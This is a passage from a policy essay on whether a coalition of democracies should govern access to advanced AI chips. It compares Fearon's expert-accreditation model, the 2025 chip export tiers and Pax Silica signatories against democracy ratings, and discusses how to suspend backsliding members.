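2. They nominate experts for long fixed terms. No government may nominate its own nationals, and each expert needs the approval of two-thirds of the members.
3. The experts review every member periodically, and applicants too, but never their own countries. They deliberate in private and publish their assessments.
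4. The experts, and not the governments, decide who joins and who stays.

Fearon expected governments to want the certificate for prestige, aid and investment. He thought losing it would embarrass them more than a low score from a private index, because they would have agreed to the review.

The Community of Democracies, which the American and Polish foreign ministers launched in 2000, is a warning about letting governments decide which states count as democracies. A small, self-appointed group of governments decided whom to invite. By 2007 the group had agreed to consider the advice of independent experts, but at American insistence it went against that advice and included Iraq and Afghanistan, whose governments American troops were defending.

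Fearon's remaining condition was that the organisation have no other important task and, above all, take no positions on international disputes. Amodei's coalition would combine accreditation with chip supply and mutual defence. Access to chips would give members a large stake in each accreditation decision, so they would put pressure on the experts. The coalition would therefore need Fearon's safeguards more than his own organisation did, and they would be harder to maintain.

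### Who has received the chips

In January 2025, in its last week, the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into tiers for buying advanced AI chips. The rule let the United States and 18 allies and partners buy them almost freely, and barred sales to China, Russia and other states under American arms embargoes. It capped every other country at roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, with more for approved companies and for governments that signed security agreements.

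The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. That same week Trump visited the Gulf, where the American and Emirati governments announced a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported a preliminary plan to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. The rule would have allowed it about a tenth of that number over nearly three years. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the export of up to 35,000 top chips each to G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one.

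The next arrangement was Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on supply chains for AI. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), seven states signed its declaration in December 2025, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026. In November ten states signed the San Francisco Declaration against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. Combs (2026) names the ten in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*.

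The table compares these arrangements with the ratings for 2025. "Capped" means the middle tier.

| State | V-Dem | EIU | Tier, January 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, Japan | Liberal democracy | Full democracy | Top | Founders of Pax Silica; signed in San Francisco |
| South Korea | Liberal democracy | Flawed democracy | Top | Founder; signed in San Francisco |
| Britain | Electoral democracy | Full democracy | Top | Founder; signed in San Francisco |
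| Taiwan | Liberal democracy | Full democracy | Top | Guest at the founding of Pax Silica |
| Canada | Electoral democracy | Full democracy | Top | Guest at the founding |
| Switzerland | Liberal democracy | Full democracy | Capped | Not a signer in San Francisco |
| Poland | Electoral democracy | Flawed democracy | Capped | In Pax Silica through the European Union |
| Israel | Electoral democracy | Flawed democracy | Capped | Founder; signed in San Francisco |
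| India | Electoral autocracy | Flawed democracy | Capped | Joined in February 2026; signed in San Francisco |
| Singapore | Electoral autocracy | Flawed democracy | Capped | Founder; signed in San Francisco |
| United Arab Emirates | Closed autocracy | Authoritarian | Capped | Chip deals; joined in January 2026; signed in San Francisco |
| Qatar | Closed autocracy | Authoritarian | Capped | Joined in January 2026; signed in San Francisco |
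| Saudi Arabia | Closed autocracy | Authoritarian | Capped | Chip deals |
| China | Closed autocracy | Authoritarian | Barred | Trump allowed sales of an older Nvidia chip in December 2025 |

The January 2025 tiers come closest to a policy based on regime type. All 19 top-tier states, including the United States, were democracies on both indices. But the top tier left out 68 of the democracies on V-Dem's list, including 15 of the 31 liberal democracies, such as Switzerland, Estonia and Chile. Switzerland had the same cap as Vietnam. A state may have had to be a democracy to enter the top tier, but that was far from enough, and most members were old American allies.

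The later arrangements did not require democracy. V-Dem classes four of the ten San Francisco signers as autocracies, and the EIU classes two. Two of the signers are absolute monarchies. Their inclusion is more significant than the absence of most democracies, which by either count is unremarkable in an agreement among ten states.

At least four of Pax Silica's 25 signatories are autocracies on V-Dem's list, so at most 21 are democracies. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced in June that the EU had signed too, but even if that signature counts for all 27 member states, at least 40 democracies were outside Pax Silica in August. Hungary, which V-Dem classes as an electoral autocracy, joined with the rest of the EU.

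Officials' stated reasons were mostly about security and trade. The Biden administration chose countries for its top tier based on their safeguards against smuggling and how well their technology sectors served shared security interests. The Commerce Department said in 2025 that the tiers would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. It justified approving chip sales to the Gulf states by citing the buyers' security commitments and American dominance in AI. Trump's adviser David Sacks argued that the Gulf states would otherwise buy Chinese chips.

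The reasons for Pax Silica were similar. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) describes its purpose as reducing global dependence on China. When India signed, Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said the partners were refusing "weaponised dependency", according to ANI's *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026). MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that nearly three dozen countries signed a separate statement committing them to pro-growth policy over strict regulation of AI. An elected parliament that wanted strict rules would find this commitment harder to accept than an emir who did not want them.

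Some of these reasons are good. A government that fears smuggling should care more about a buyer's customs service than about its parliament, and it makes sense to include Singapore because much of the chip trade passes through it. But these are reasons of geopolitical alignment. The members share a willingness to work with Washington and keep their distance from Beijing, and an argument about accountable government does not describe or justify that.

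### What a breach of the principle proves

Defenders of democratic leadership can answer that breaking a principle does not refute it. The sale of chips to Abu Dhabi does not show that regime type is irrelevant, just as a government's use of torture does not show that torture is acceptable. Amodei and Anthropic have argued for tighter controls on China while Washington loosened them. They can say that they are describing what governments should do, and that governments badly need the advice, given their record.

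This is correct but incomplete. It also means no one can use the moral argument to defend the existing arrangements. If the American government refuses chips to one autocracy and sells them to another, its reason for refusing cannot be that the buyer is an autocracy. OpenAI has the same problem with its project in the United Arab Emirates.

The governments that made these choices would also run the proposed coalition. Amodei's plan names no outside judge of who meets its entry standards, so the members would decide. If they have twice preferred a useful monarchy to a less useful democracy, outsiders should expect them to do it again.

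Advocates face the same temptation. In July 2025 Wired published a memo in which Amodei told his staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the Gulf. He wrote that he disliked enriching dictators, but that it was hard to run a company on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. That September Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined an Anthropic funding round. Accepting Qatar's investment is different from selling it chips, and Amodei was open about the compromise. Still, if an advocate this committed makes an exception under commercial pressure, finance ministers are unlikely to do better.

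A defender could instead drop the word "democracy" and rely on the test of conduct in Amodei's June plan, which a monarchy could pass. This policy would be consistent and much better than the present mixture, but the defender would no longer be claiming that democracies should decide.

### When a member stops being a democracy

A coalition of democracies needs a way to remove members that stop being democratic, and the precedents are not encouraging. Colonels seized power in Greece in 1967. The Council of Europe, whose purpose is to protect human rights and democracy, pushed for Greece's suspension until Greece withdrew in 1969 to avoid it. NATO kept Greece as a member throughout the dictatorship because it wanted Greek bases and troops. It had also admitted Portugal in 1949 under a dictator. A coalition on AI that included mutual defence would have the same reasons as NATO to keep undemocratic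 members.

Slow democratic decline is harder to deal with than a coup. The African Union regularly suspends governments that take power by force, since a coup is easy to recognize. The European Parliament began proceedings against Hungary in 2018, but suspending Hungary's vote required the agreement of every other member state, and Poland's government protected Hungary for years. The EU got further by withholding money. The disagreement over the American scores supports Buchanan and Keohane's view that outsiders cannot judge slow decline reliably.

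A workable rule would probably avoid a single cut-off, which could expel a grey-zone country one year and readmit it the next. Experts chosen on Fearon's model could review all members every year, and a member that fell clearly below the line in two consecutive reviews would lose its vote on rules that bind others. It could keep buying chips for hospitals and universities, because its citizens would be no less deserving, but not for its police and intelligence services. It would regain its full vote after a free election and a good review.

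The hardest case is the United States. If the coalition had used Polity's ratings to decide membership, it would have lost its leader in 2020. Under V-Dem's ratings, it would lose its leader soon if the next editions repeated last year's fall in the US score. No panel can make the United States give up chips that American companies design. But the other members could stop treating American rules as the coalition's rules, and the allies that build chip-making machines could use them as leverage, if they had agreed to do so beforehand.
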